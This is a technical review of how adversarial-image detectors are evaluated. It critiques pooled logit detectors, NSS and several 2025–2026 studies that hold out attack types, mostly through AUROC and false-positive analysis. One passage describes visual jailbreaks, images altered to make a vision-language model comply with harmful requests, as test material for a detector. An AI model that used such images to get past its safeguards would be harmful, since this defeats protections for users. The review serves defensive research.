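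The likely explanation is that the NSS curve stops before the false positive rate (FPR) reaches 100%, and the calculation leaves out the missing part. The same pattern appears when Granese and colleagues train NSS at other sizes and test each version on MEAD's attacks. On SVHN, the version trained at 0.5 never has an FPR above 3.1% or an AUROC above 3.0%. Against one group of attacks, it has an AUROC of 3.0% and an FPR of 0.1%, which would make it nearly always wrong by AUROC and nearly perfect by FPR. The version in the matched tests, trained at 0.0625, never exceeds an FPR of 91.3%. A curve can stop early if many natural images share the lowest possible score and no threshold in the calculation flags them.

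If that is what happened, completing the curve would add as much as 8.7 points of AUROC and bring 91.3 / 0.0 to about 100.0 / 0.0. NSS would then be ahead of the pool on both measures in every SVHN test that includes the Gini loss. The pool's higher AUROC on SVHN is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

### Adding NSS to the pool

Since NSS is strong where the logit detectors are weak, adding it to the pool looks like an obvious improvement. The results are mixed.

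| Test | Pool | Pool with NSS | NSS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 0.03125, ACE+KL | 99.9 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.2 | 91.0 / 35.0 |
| CIFAR10, 0.125, all four | 96.8 / 7.8 | 97.1 / 3.2 | 99.6 / 0.6 |
| SVHN, 0.03125, ACE+KL | 97.4 / 13.5 | 99.3 / 0.5 | 90.0 / 0.9 |
| SVHN, 0.0625, all four | 94.6 / 6.0 | 87.4 / 13.0 | 91.2 / 0.0 |
| SVHN, 0.125, ACE+Gini | 94.8 / 5.6 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 91.3 / 0.0 |
| SVHN, 0.125, FR+Gini | 93.7 / 7.0 | 94.6 / 10.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 |

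NSS helps when it gives a high output to a Gini attack that the logit detectors miss, or a very low output to an ambiguous natural image that one of them would flag. On CIFAR10 at 0.125, NSS lowers the pool's FPR from 7.8% to 3.2%.

But NSS alone has an FPR of 0.6% on that test, so the defender would do better to discard the other detectors. NSS alone also beats the pool that includes it on both measures in all 24 Gini tests on CIFAR10 at 0.125 and above. The pool does worse when another detector gives a different answer from NSS with high confidence.

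On SVHN, adding NSS sometimes makes the pool much worse. In the four-loss test at attack size 0.0625, for example, AUROC falls from 94.6% to 87.4%. The FPR of that enlarged pool is 13.0% at every attack size from 0.0625 to 0.5. Natural images' scores don't depend on attack size, so the pool must be wrongly flagging the same images each time.

Even a detector with almost no ranking errors can hurt the mixture if its outputs are poorly calibrated, as these invented outputs for two images show:

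| | Attacked image | Natural image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Detector 2 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Mixture of 1 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| NSS | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mixture with NSS | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The original mixture and NSS both rank the attacked image higher than the natural image, but the new mixture ranks it lower. For the attacked image, the NSS output lies between the other two and doesn't change the score. For the natural image, the NSS output is the new highest and nearly triples the score. NSS is a support vector machine, which doesn't naturally produce probabilities, so poorly calibrated outputs are a plausible cause of the SVHN result. Confirming this would require the individual outputs, which the tables don't include.

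The effect of adding a detector also depends on which others are in the pool. On SVHN at 0.125 and above, adding NSS to a pool with the Gini detector raises FPR if the FR detector is also present and lowers it otherwise. A tester can discover this by trying each combination, but the defender in this threat model has no data and so can't tell whether a new detector will help or hurt.

### How closely the attacks match the training

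Granese and colleagues say they trained each shallow detector at a single perturbation size and then tested it at all six. The SVHN results are consistent with this, because they are almost identical at 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.5, which would be surprising if the detectors had changed between sizes.

| | Shallow detectors | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (PGD) | Matches | Matches |
| Norm ($L_\infty$) | Matches | Matches |
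| Loss | Matches | Not stated |
| Size, CIFAR10 | Matches at 0.125 only | Matches at 0.03125 only |
| Size, SVHN | Matches at 0.25 only | Matches at 0.0625 only |

Only ten of the 60 tests on each dataset therefore match the pool's training in all four respects. In the other 50, the attack is between a quarter and four times the training size on CIFAR10, and between an eighth and twice the training size on SVHN.

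The mismatch seems to matter mainly when the attack is much smaller than in training. On SVHN, the ACE and KL pool has an FPR of 0.0% at its training size of 0.25 and 13.5% at 0.03125. Part of that difference may arise because small attacks are harder to detect in general.

No test uses a perturbation size that both NSS and the pool were trained on, so the comparison isn't like for like. On CIFAR10, each tends to beat the other at the size the other was trained on. The pool leads on all ten combinations at 0.03125, NSS's training size, and NSS leads on six at 0.125, the pool's training size. Granese and colleagues suggest that NSS does well when the norm and size are similar to those in training. For PGD in $L_\infty$, though, it does better at four to 16 times its training size than at the training size. The visibility of the pixel changes appears to matter more than whether NSS was trained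 on that size.

Training the pool at the same size as the test attacks isn't always best either. In MEAD's test at 0.03125, which adds FGSM and BIM attacks, a pool trained at 0.125 has an AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 67.2% for one trained at 0.03125.

There is a reasonable case for using different training sizes when choosing between finished systems, since each should be tested at a size that suits it. On average over MEAD's $L_\infty$ groups, the pool does best with the sizes that Granese and colleagues chose. NSS also does best with its chosen size in every $L_1$ and $L_2$ group on CIFAR10. The matched tests can show which system is better to use, but not whether combining detectors helps, because the pool and NSS also differ in input and type of model.

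### Uses and limits of a matched test

A matched test is a good way to check a combination rule, because the pool is known to contain relevant detectors. If the combination does badly, the cause is probably the rule, its implementation or a weak detector, rather than an unfamiliar attack. To tell these causes apart, a tester should also score each member alone, the plain average and the highest output. The matched tables include none of these scores for the shallow detectors, so they don't show whether the mixture is better than simpler rules or than its best member. The tables allow that comparison for NSS, and on CIFAR10 the mixture often does worse.

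The combinations also need to be hard enough. In the 24 CIFAR10 tests without Gini, the pool's AUROC is always 99.9% or 100.0%. The ACE, KL and FR detectors probably detect one another's attacks, so almost any sensible rule would do well on these tests. The Gini tests are more informative because the detectors in the pool are more likely to disagree.

A matched score is also an upper reference point for measuring how much performance falls when the test includes unmatched attacks. For a fair comparison, the number of attacks per image should stay the same, because the all-or-nothing rule lowers the score as attacks are added, whether or not they are matched. The matched tests use two to four attacks per image, while MEAD's $L_\infty$ groups use 12 or 13.

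An unmatched attack can be easier to detect than a matched one, so the reference point isn't a strict maximum. On CIFAR10 with attacks of size 0.125, the four-detector pool scores 97.3 / 7.2 on the PGD attack with the Gini loss, which matches its training exactly. It scores 99.3 / 2.4 on FGSM with the same loss and size, although none of the detectors was trained on FGSM.

A matched test doesn't measure how a detector will handle an attack that its developer didn't anticipate. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* says that existing detectors often rely on "attack-specific assumptions". In a matched test, those assumptions are true by design, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a detector could work without them.

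A defender also can't easily achieve the matched setting by training more detectors. Granese and colleagues needed an hour and 45 minutes to train one shallow detector. At that rate, training one for each of MEAD's 134 attack strategies would take almost ten days on the same machine, and a new attack would still have no matching detector.

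## Running the test with attacks the pool was not trained on

A tester can turn a matched test into an unmatched one by adding other attacks while keeping the detectors, dataset and norm the same. For the $L_\infty$ norm, Granese and colleagues use MEAD's groups of 12 or 13 attacks. These groups contain the four PGD attacks from the matched test, plus FGSM, BIM and, at two sizes, one further attack. The pool always contains all four shallow detectors.

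Each cell again gives AUROC followed by FPR at 95% TPR.

| Size | CIFAR10, matched | CIFAR10, unmatched | SVHN, matched | SVHN, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 95.6 / 18.8 | 82.3 / 59.8 | 91.9 / 25.9 | 81.4 / 64.8 |
| 0.0625 | 97.3 / 8.0 | 92.0 / 29.6 | 94.6 / 6.0 | 89.1 / 33.3 |
| 0.125 (adds Square Attack) | 96.8 / 7.8 | 88.9 / 40.8 | 94.8 / 6.0 | 89.2 / 29.0 |
| 0.25 | 96.5 / 8.1 | 95.9 / 8.8 | 94.8 / 6.0 | 92.3 / 16.4 |
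| 0.3125 (adds CW) | 96.3 / 8.2 | 80.0 / 61.2 | 94.8 / 6.0 | 88.2 / 33.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.5 / 8.1 | 94.6 / 9.7 | 94.8 / 6.0 | 92.9 / 14.4 |

The pool does worse in all 12 comparisons. On average, AUROC falls by 7.6 points and FPR rises by 25 on CIFAR10, while AUROC falls by 5.4 and FPR rises by 23 on SVHN. The changes vary widely around these averages. On CIFAR10, AUROC falls by only 0.6 points at 0.25, which could be chance, but by 16.3 points at 0.3125. A defender who wants to catch 95% of attacked images at 0.3125 would flag 8.2% of natural images in the matched test and 61.2% in the unmatched one.

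Perturbation size can't explain this pattern, because 0.3125 lies between two sizes with small falls. The explanation has to be in the attacks themselves.

### One hard attack or many ordinary ones

A group's score can fall because one attack in it is hard to detect, or because a few misses on each of many attacks add up under the all-or-nothing rule. These causes need different remedies. Granese and colleagues also tested the pool on each CIFAR10 attack separately, and those results make it much easier to tell the causes apart.

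Subtracting AUROC from 100% gives the share of pairs, each with one attacked and one natural image, that the detector ranks in the wrong order. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the detector misranks a pair if even one version of the attacked image scores below the natural image. If $m_k$ is the share of misranked pairs for attack $k$ alone, then for the whole group

$$\max_k m_k \;\le\; m_{\text{group}} \;\le\; \sum_k m_k$$

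The upper limit always holds. The lower one requires every attack to succeed on every image, so it is only approximate here. A group near the lower limit gets its score from its hardest attack, and a group near the upper limit gets it from misses that fall on different images. (These limits are not in the paper, but anyone can calculate them from its tables.)

| Size | Hardest attack for the pool | Misranked, hardest attack | Misranked, whole group | Sum over all attacks |
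|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | FGSM with ACE | 10.8% | 17.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.0625 | FGSM with KL | 3.8% | 8.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.125 | Square Attack | 8.8% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| 0.25 | PGD with Gini | 2.9% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 0.3125 | CW | 19.3% | 20.0% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | BIM with Gini | 3.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |

At 0.3125, CW alone lowers the pool's AUROC to 80.7%, and adding the other 12 attacks lowers it only slightly further, to 80.0%. At 0.125, the Square Attack has a similar effect, with an AUROC of 91.2% on that attack alone and 88.9% on the whole group.

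Accumulation matters more at 0.03125, where the pool scores at least 89.2% on every single attack but only 82.3% on all 12 together. Most of the accumulated misses still come from attacks unfamiliar to the pool. The four FGSM attacks account for 36.2 of the 57.6 points in the sum, and the four matched PGD attacks for only 8.0.

By contrast, the pool detects BIM about as well as PGD, even though it was not trained on BIM. At 0.25, its AUROC for BIM is 99.3% with the ACE, KL and FR losses and 97.4% with Gini, all within 0.3 points of the PGD scores. Similar scores make sense because BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point. The number of unmatched attacks in a test is therefore a poor measure of how much the test differs from the attacks used in training. For the same reason, the domain-shift bound depends on the distance between attacks, although that distance is hard to measure.

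### A control for the number of attacks

The two tests also differ in the number of attacks per image. A tester could remove that difference by repeating the matched attacks:

1. Run PGD with each of the four losses from three different random starting points, which gives 12 matched attacks per image.
2. For the groups with 13 attacks, run the Gini attack from a fourth starting point.
3. Score the pool on these attacks under the all-or-nothing rule, using only images that also appear in the unmatched test.
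4. Subtract this score from the ordinary matched score to get the cost of having more attacks.
5. Subtract the unmatched score from this score to get the cost of unfamiliar attacks.

Repeated PGD runs probably resemble one another more than PGD resembles FGSM, so the detector's misses on them will overlap more. The control may then understate how much a larger number of attacks hurts the detector. A check that takes less compute instead reduces the unmatched test to four attacks. A tester who has stored the detector's scores can average over all 495 ways to choose four attacks out of 12 without generating new images.

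Granese and colleagues report neither control, but their results set a lower bound on the AUROC of the first. At 0.03125, the pool misranks 4.4% of pairs in the matched test. If each run scored about the same, three runs combined would misrank at most 13.2% of pairs, even if they had no errors in common. The control's AUROC would therefore be at least 86.8%. The unmatched score is 82.3%, so the unfamiliar attacks must account for at least 4.5 points of the 13.3-point fall. They probably account for much more, because repeated runs would surely miss many of the same images.

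At 0.0625, the same calculation gives a minimum of 91.9% for the control. The unmatched score is 92.0%, so the published results can't rule out that numbers alone explain the fall there.

### A stronger set of four attacks

A test with AutoAttack comes closer to a fair comparison. Granese and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to detection by keeping every successful version of each image and applying the all-or-nothing rule. Their results list its usual four attacks, including FAB and the Square Attack. If they used only these four, the test has as many attacks per image as the matched test.

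The pool does much worse on this set than on MEAD's larger groups. In $L_\infty$, its AUROC stays between 75.7% and 78.6% at all six sizes, and its FPR between 57.6% and 61.0%. The AUROC averages about 20 points below the matched scores, compared with 7.6 points below for MEAD's groups. A few well-chosen attacks can therefore reduce detection performance more than a dozen similar ones.

The scores hardly change as the perturbation size grows sixteenfold. FAB may be one reason, because it looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so a larger budget makes little difference to it. CW also tries to keep its changes small, and the pool's FPR on CW in $L_\infty$ is a similar 60.9%. But the results don't include separate scores for the four attacks, so we can't confirm FAB's role. They also don't include NSS, so they don't show whether the pool still beats a single detector on these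 attacks.

### Attacks in other norms

MEAD's $L_1$ and $L_2$ groups change the norm instead of the algorithm. Each PGD group has four attacks, with the same losses as the matched test, so the number of attacks can't explain any difference. The table lists a selection of sizes, followed by the attacks that form a group of their own.

| Attack | Pool, CIFAR10 | NSS, CIFAR10 | Pool, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
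| PGD, $L_1$, 5 | 62.1 / 87.1 | 48.5 / 94.2 | 76.9 / 78.9 |
| PGD, $L_1$, 10 | 56.8 / 90.4 | 54.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 82.7 |
| PGD, $L_1$, 20 | 78.7 / 73.1 | 63.5 / 82.3 | 83.6 / 60.6 |
| PGD, $L_1$, 40 | 92.1 / 26.4 | 76.1 / 67.3 | 92.7 / 20.0 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.25 | 57.2 / 90.3 | 53.2 / 91.2 | 74.1 / 81.6 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 2 | 91.9 / 24.2 | 82.6 / 62.3 | 94.9 / 5.3 |
| CW, $L_2$ | 53.4 / 92.3 | 56.4 / 90.8 | 54.2 / 92.0 |
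| DeepFool | 82.3 / 53.7 | 57.0 / 91.7 | 94.9 / 12.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 86.1 / 49.0 | 66.1 / 87.0 | 96.0 / 10.2 |
| Spatial transformation | 82.7 / 52.4 | 88.5 / 38.8 | 90.2 / 23.2 |

The size of an attack seems to matter more than its norm. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 0.03125, the smallest size in the $L_\infty$ tests, gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.73 and an $L_1$ distance of 96, so the $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 1.5 or 2 are about the same size as the smallest $L_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR10, the pool's AUROC is 91.9% on both of those $L_2$ groups, 3.7 points lower than the 95.6% in the matched test at 0.03125. The $L_1$ budgets are all much smaller than 96, which helps explain why the pool does so badly on the smallest of them.

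Smaller attacks aren't always harder to detect, however. The pool does better at an $L_1$ budget of 5 than at 10, on both datasets. The separate CIFAR10 scores for each loss suggest a reason:

| $L_1$ budget | ACE | KL | FR | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 40 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

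The Gini attack is the hardest to detect with a budget of 40, as with PGD in $L_\infty$, but by far the easiest with a budget of 10. The ACE, KL and FR detectors were trained on much larger attacks, which can cause extremely confident mistakes, while the Gini detector was trained on images near the decision boundary. An ACE attack with a budget of 10 may produce mistakes between these extremes, with about the same confidence as the classifier's ordinary predictions, and none of the four detectors has learned to flag such mistakes.

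The same gap could explain the pool's near-chance AUROC on CW in $L_2$, since CW stops once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. DeepFool also stops close to the boundary, but the pool detects it fairly well, so a small change to the image isn't enough to hide an attack from these detectors. Comparing the logits of the images in each group would test this explanation.

### NSS and the Square Attack

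Granese and colleagues report that the pool's AUROC is up to 79.5 points higher than that of NSS with "as many as 13 different simultaneous adversarial attacks". The separate scores show that a single attack causes this gap, so the result is not evidence that combining detectors helps most when there are many attacks.

NSS scores 9.4 / 99.9 both on the group at 0.125 and on the Square Attack alone, while its AUROC is at least 99.3% on each of the other 12 attacks. Those 12 attacks together account for at most 4.8% of misranked pairs, so without the Square Attack, NSS would score at least 95%, and the pool would score between about 88% and 97%. At 0.0625 and 0.25, where the groups contain only these 12 kinds of attack, NSS leads the pool by 4.0 and 1.4 points. Removing one attack out of 13 would therefore probably turn the pool's largest lead into a small deficit.

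NSS ranks Square Attack images backwards so consistently that reversing its output would produce a good detector for this one attack. The attack adds blocks of uniform colour, which may change the image statistics in the opposite way from PGD's fine-grained noise.

The gap also depends on how NSS was trained. When Granese and colleagues train it on attacks of size 0.3125 instead of 0.03125, its AUROC on the same group rises to 33.8%, which would reduce the pool's lead to 55.1 points.

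The pool's scores also suggest that most images in the group have a Square Attack version, although MEAD's counts put the attack's success rate at only about 36% of images. The pool's FPR on the Square Attack alone is 39.6%. If only 36% of the images had a Square Attack version, a threshold that missed 5% of those versions would miss less than 2% of the group's images because of this attack. The pool's FPR on the group should then be clearly lower than 39.6%, but it is 40.8%. Either the success counts are wrong or the scoring kept versions that failed to fool the classifier.

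A second headline figure, a 90.3-point improvement in FPR at a size of 0.5, has a similar origin. NSS has an FPR of 100.0% on that group, but only two of the 12 attacks are responsible, FGSM with the FR and Gini losses. On each of the other ten, its FPR is 0.6%. The scores for FGSM with FR show how the problem develops:

| Size | NSS, AUROC | NSS, FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 0.6% |
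| 0.3125 | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.9% | 100.0% |

One would expect these numbers if NSS gave its lowest scores to about 2%, 4% and then 15% of the attacked images, and ranked nearly all the others correctly. Once that share exceeds 5%, any threshold that catches 95% of the attacked images also flags every natural image. The FPR therefore changes much more abruptly than the detector does.

The pool still has a real advantage on these attacks. A defender who expects the Square Attack should not use NSS alone, and the pool's scores vary much less. Across the six $L_\infty$ groups on CIFAR10, the pool's AUROC ranges from 80.0% to 95.9%, while that of NSS ranges from 9.4% to 97.3%. On SVHN at 0.25, adding FGSM and BIM changes NSS's scores from 91.3 / 0.0 to 51.6 / 88.9. Even if the calculation left out the end of the NSS curve, as it seems to have done in the matched tests, NSS falls far more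 than the pool does.

### Where NSS still leads

On CIFAR10, the pool has the higher AUROC in 19 of MEAD's 24 groups. NSS leads in the other five:

| Group | Pool | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03125 | 82.3 / 59.8 | 83.0 / 55.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.0625 | 92.0 / 29.6 | 96.0 / 17.2 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.25 | 95.9 / 8.8 | 97.3 / 0.6 |
| CW, $L_2$ | 53.4 / 92.3 | 56.4 / 90.8 |
| Spatial transformation | 82.7 / 52.4 | 88.5 / 38.8 |

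The paper's discussion says that the pool beats NSS on $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks with every algorithm, but CW is an exception. It also says that the pool is slightly weaker for small $L_\infty$ perturbations. But NSS leads in every $L_\infty$ group except those with the Square Attack, CW or the very large FGSM attacks, and its lead extends to perturbations of 0.25, which are not small. The pool's clearest advantage is on PGD in $L_1$ and $L_2$, where it leads in all 14 groups by 2.8 to 19.4 points.

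On SVHN, NSS has the higher AUROC at 0.03125 and on the spatial transformation attack. It is probably better at 0.0625 too, although the AUROC figures there slightly favor the pool (89.1% to 88.9%). NSS has an FPR of only 0.7% in that group, compared with the pool's 33.3%, and a complete curve with an FPR of 0.7% would have an AUROC of at least 94.3%.

### The size of the training attacks

Granese and colleagues trained versions of the pool on attacks of each of the six sizes and tested them all on MEAD's groups. The table averages the CIFAR10 results by norm.

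| Training size | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Spatial transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 72.6% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 84.8% |
| 0.0625 | **80.0%** | **78.7%** | 83.9% | **85.0%** |
| 0.125 (chosen) | 76.6% | 75.8% | **89.0%** | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 71.3% | 69.8% | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.3125 | 69.8% | 67.6% | 82.9% | 70.3% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 63.1% | 78.2% | 63.1% |

The chosen size is best only for $L_\infty$. A pool trained at 0.0625 does better on average in the other three columns and over all 24 groups. Training on small attacks helps most against attacks that make small changes. For DeepFool, the pool trained at 0.03125 scores 91.0 / 22.0, compared with 81.6 / 55.5 for the one trained at 0.125. But the pool trained at 0.03125 does badly on large $L_\infty$ attacks, with an AUROC of 58.3% at a size of 0.5.

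The differences between rows are as large as many of the drops from matched to unmatched attacks. Reducing the training size from 0.125 to 0.03125 lowers the $L_\infty$ average by 22 points, about three times the average drop in the first table of this section. A score on unmatched attacks therefore depends as much on the choice of training attacks as on the rule for combining detectors. The choice matters less on SVHN, where the $L_\infty$ averages range from 78.5% to 88.9%.

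Another risk is choosing the training size by looking at the test results. The paper refers readers to these same tables for the choice of size. If Granese and colleagues did choose it that way, the new attacks influenced the pool somewhat, although no detector trained on them. A tester can avoid this by fixing the size before running the unmatched test. The problem doesn't arise for a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training, such as the one in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*.

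### Changing the members of the pool

In the unmatched setting, unlike in the matched tests, a tester can change the pool while keeping the attacks fixed. Granese and colleagues tried every combination of the four shallow detectors and NSS on MEAD's attacks. They conclude that the pool needs the Gini detector but that it isn't good enough alone. Combining it with even one other detector gave unexpectedly good results.

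This fits the way the minimax mixture works. ACE, KL and FR are near-copies of one another, so adding the Gini detector is more likely to supply a new highest or lowest output than adding a second or third of them. Still, "necessary" describes a pattern in average AUROC for these five detectors, and another detector that recognises images near the decision boundary might do just as well.

In the 2023 version of the work, Granese and colleagues added NSS to the full pool and tested it on the five CIFAR10 groups where NSS had beaten the pool.

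| Group | Pool | Pool with NSS | NSS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03125 | 82.3 / 59.7 | 89.9 / 34.4 | 83.0 / 55.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.0625 | 92.0 / 29.6 | 96.4 / 9.0 | 96.0 / 17.2 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.25 | 95.9 / 8.8 | 96.7 / 3.5 | 97.3 / 0.6 |
| CW, $L_2$ | 53.4 / 92.2 | 54.1 / 91.3 | 56.4 / 90.8 |
| Spatial transformation | 82.7 / 52.4 | 87.3 / 35.4 | 88.5 / 38.8 |

The larger pool has a higher AUROC than the original in every row. At 0.03125, it also beats NSS by almost seven points, which is good evidence that the pixel statistics and the logits detect different images. But NSS alone still has the highest AUROC in three of the five rows.

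Adding feature squeezing helps even more where the logit detectors are weakest. It improves the pool from 53.4 / 92.2 to 86.4 / 46.8 on CW in $L_2$, and from 56.8 / 90.6 to 76.8 / 64.5 on PGD with an $L_1$ budget of 10. Feature squeezing uses simplified copies of the image, which provide information that the ten logits of a single prediction don't contain, so no choice of weights for the four shallow detectors could have supplied it.

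Both experiments cover only the groups where the added detector had beaten the pool, and so was most likely to help. The NSS results leave out the group with the Square Attack. NSS tends to give those images low scores, and a new lowest output pulls the mixture down, so adding NSS could well make the pool worse there. Anyone who adds a detector should rerun all 24 groups, including those where it does badly.

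## How recent studies hold out attack types

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test single detectors instead of pools. A tester can then make an attack unmatched by leaving it out of the detector's training data. The cleanest design trains one detector with the attack and another without it, then scores both on the same test images. The gap between the two scores shows how much worse a detector performs when its training data leaves out the attack. The published tests follow this design to varying degrees.

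### Four tests on images

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics of each image, mostly about its frequencies and the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and passes them to a small classifier. The study trains the classifier on one of FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet (a ready-made collection of adversarial images) and tests it on the other three.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, the classifier under attack is CLIP, a model that scores how well a text describes an image. The detector compares each image with 70 general prompts, summarises the similarities in 43 numbers and passes them to a small network. In the held-out test, this network is trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks.

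In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) train on FGSM and PGD, and hold out CW, the Square Attack, a spatial transformation and a patch pasted onto the image. They use a secret key to round pixel values to nearby prime numbers, then compare an image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the classifier's hidden layer. They make this comparison using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points can be matched to those within another.

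NeuroTrace, from Ben Hmida and colleagues, records which parts of the classifier an input activates and how they connect, then trains a neural network on the resulting graphs. To hold out attack types, the researchers train the detector on white-box attacks and test it on black-box ones, then do the reverse.

The table averages the published results over attacks and, where there are several, over datasets and classifiers.

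| Detector | Measure | Same attack | Held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, XGBoost version | AUROC | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost version | Accuracy | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Response profiles | AUROC | 98.5% | 94.8% |
| Prime quantization | Accuracy | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| NeuroTrace | Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.6% |

All four studies score each attack separately, so these figures aren't comparable with the pool's scores under the all-or-nothing rule.

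### A good ranking with a bad threshold

In FeatureLens, holding out the attack lowers the accuracy of XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, by 4.5 points but lowers its AUROC by only 0.3 points. The lowest held-out accuracy is 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet. The network's AUROC on the same test is 99.2%, so it ranks the images almost perfectly, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

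A short calculation shows how much a better threshold would recover. Let $J$ be the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate at any threshold. The ROC curve can't rise above that gap, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-J)^2$$

With an AUROC of 99.19%, $J$ must be at least 87.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the best accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, or at least 93.6%. More than half of the detector's errors therefore come from the threshold. (Choosing a good one without examples of the attack is a separate problem.)

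The best version of FeatureLens also depends on the measure. Of the three, the support vector machine is the least accurate on familiar attacks (98.1%) but the most accurate on held-out ones (96.9%). Yang and colleagues name XGBoost the best overall, which is true for AUROC but not for accuracy.

Both comparison methods in this study train on the same attacks as FeatureLens, and both lose more AUROC on held-out attacks. HSGL, which looks for unusual activation patterns inside the classifier, falls from 99.0% to 84.4%. AaD, which measures how hard the image is to attack again, falls from 89.6% to 82.5%. The held-out averages for all methods include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, but this changes the averages little where the individual scores make it possible to check.

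### How different the held-out attack is

The response-profile study shows most clearly how the distance between training and test attacks affects detection, because it uses the same data splits for the detectors trained on each attack and the detector trained only on PGD. Each AUROC below is an average over three datasets and three versions of CLIP.

| Held-out attack | Relation to PGD | Trained on this attack | Trained on PGD only |
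|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Contains two versions of PGD | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum to the same kind of search | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| CW | Also minimises the size of the change | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Flow | Warps the image instead of adding to pixel values | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The flow attack is the easiest to detect when the detector was trained on it and the hardest when it was held out. Holding it out raises the share of misranked pairs from 0.4% to 7.2%. An attack's difficulty in a matched test is therefore a poor predictor of its difficulty when held out.

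AutoAttack and MI-FGSM are closely related to PGD, so half of this test is fairly easy. It is even easier on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, where AutoAttack ran in a simplified iterative mode. The flow result is therefore a better guide than the average to how a detector handles a new kind of attack.

The names of two attacks also don't show how different they are. The CW attack has a setting for the margin by which the wrong class must beat the others. Kaul and colleagues set it to 0, so the wrong class only just has to win, while the response-profile study sets it to 10. Detectors that use the classifier's outputs could catch one of these versions much more easily than the other.

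None of the four studies changes only the loss, although doing so sharply reduced a detector's accuracy in MEAD's two-dimensional experiment. A detector can therefore pass every test in the table above and still lose accuracy when only the loss changes. The white-box and black-box split in NeuroTrace leaves a similar uncertainty, because it separates attacks by what the attacker knows, while a detector receives only the resulting image.

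Yang and colleagues also make a larger change, to the attacker's goal, by testing FeatureLens on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model comply with a harmful request. Accuracy is 86.8% when no pixel changes by more than 16/255 and 98.2% when there is no limit. They present this as a new attack, but they split the jailbreak images 80:20 into training and test sets, so if the detector was trained on the 80%, it was matched to the attack.

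### Checking that only the training changed

Kaul and colleagues' results show a drop of only two points, but the scores for feature squeezing, one of their comparison methods, cast doubt on it. Feature squeezing never trains on attacks, so changing the training attacks should not affect its scores. Yet its average accuracy on the four held-out attacks rises from 79.2% in the main experiment to 91.6%. On the patch attack, the share of adversarial images it detects rises from 57% to 89%, while its false alarm rate falls from about 21% to 10%.

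Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once. The images or some other setting must have changed too, and the new test was apparently easier, at least for feature squeezing. The two-point drop may therefore understate how much unfamiliar attacks hurt performance. Any detector that doesn't train on attacks can serve as this kind of control, and including one takes almost no extra work.

The new detector was trained on FGSM and PGD images, while feature squeezing and MagNet used only natural images. Feature squeezing still did slightly better on the Square Attack, with 94.5% accuracy against 93.5%. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test set of 200 images, so the lead may be two images.

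NeuroTrace does better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, and the held-out attacks' unfamiliarity can't explain the improvement. The held-out detectors train on three attacks instead of one, and the tests also differ in size. Each same-attack test uses 200 natural and 200 adversarial images, while the held-out percentages, such as 93.33% and 98.33%, are consistent with a test of 30 each. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial images would catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so a detector with a perfect score may still miss a fair number of adversarial images in general.

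The attacks in this study can also change each input by up to 0.3, almost a third of its range. Changes that large may leave traces that depend little on which attack made them.

Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a single NeuroTrace detector on all six attacks. It reaches at least 99.75% accuracy on each, and they don't call it attack-agnostic. Their comparison of NeuroTrace with CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, is uneven. CIGA trains only on natural inputs, while three of the six NeuroTrace scores in the comparison are identical to those of the detector trained on every attack.

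### A detector that trains on no attacks

The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* is not trained on adversarial images. It measures how closely an image matches each of ten prompts, such as "An image with digital distortions". It then combines the ten similarities along the direction in which 200 natural images vary most.

The study can't show a loss for this detector because there is no same-attack version to compare it with. It can show one for a comparison method, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's hidden-layer activations lie from those of natural images. Only one of that method's two versions is tuned for each attack. The table gives average AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet.

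| Classifier under attack | CLIP detector | Mahalanobis, tuned for each attack | Mahalanobis, general |
|---|---|---|---|
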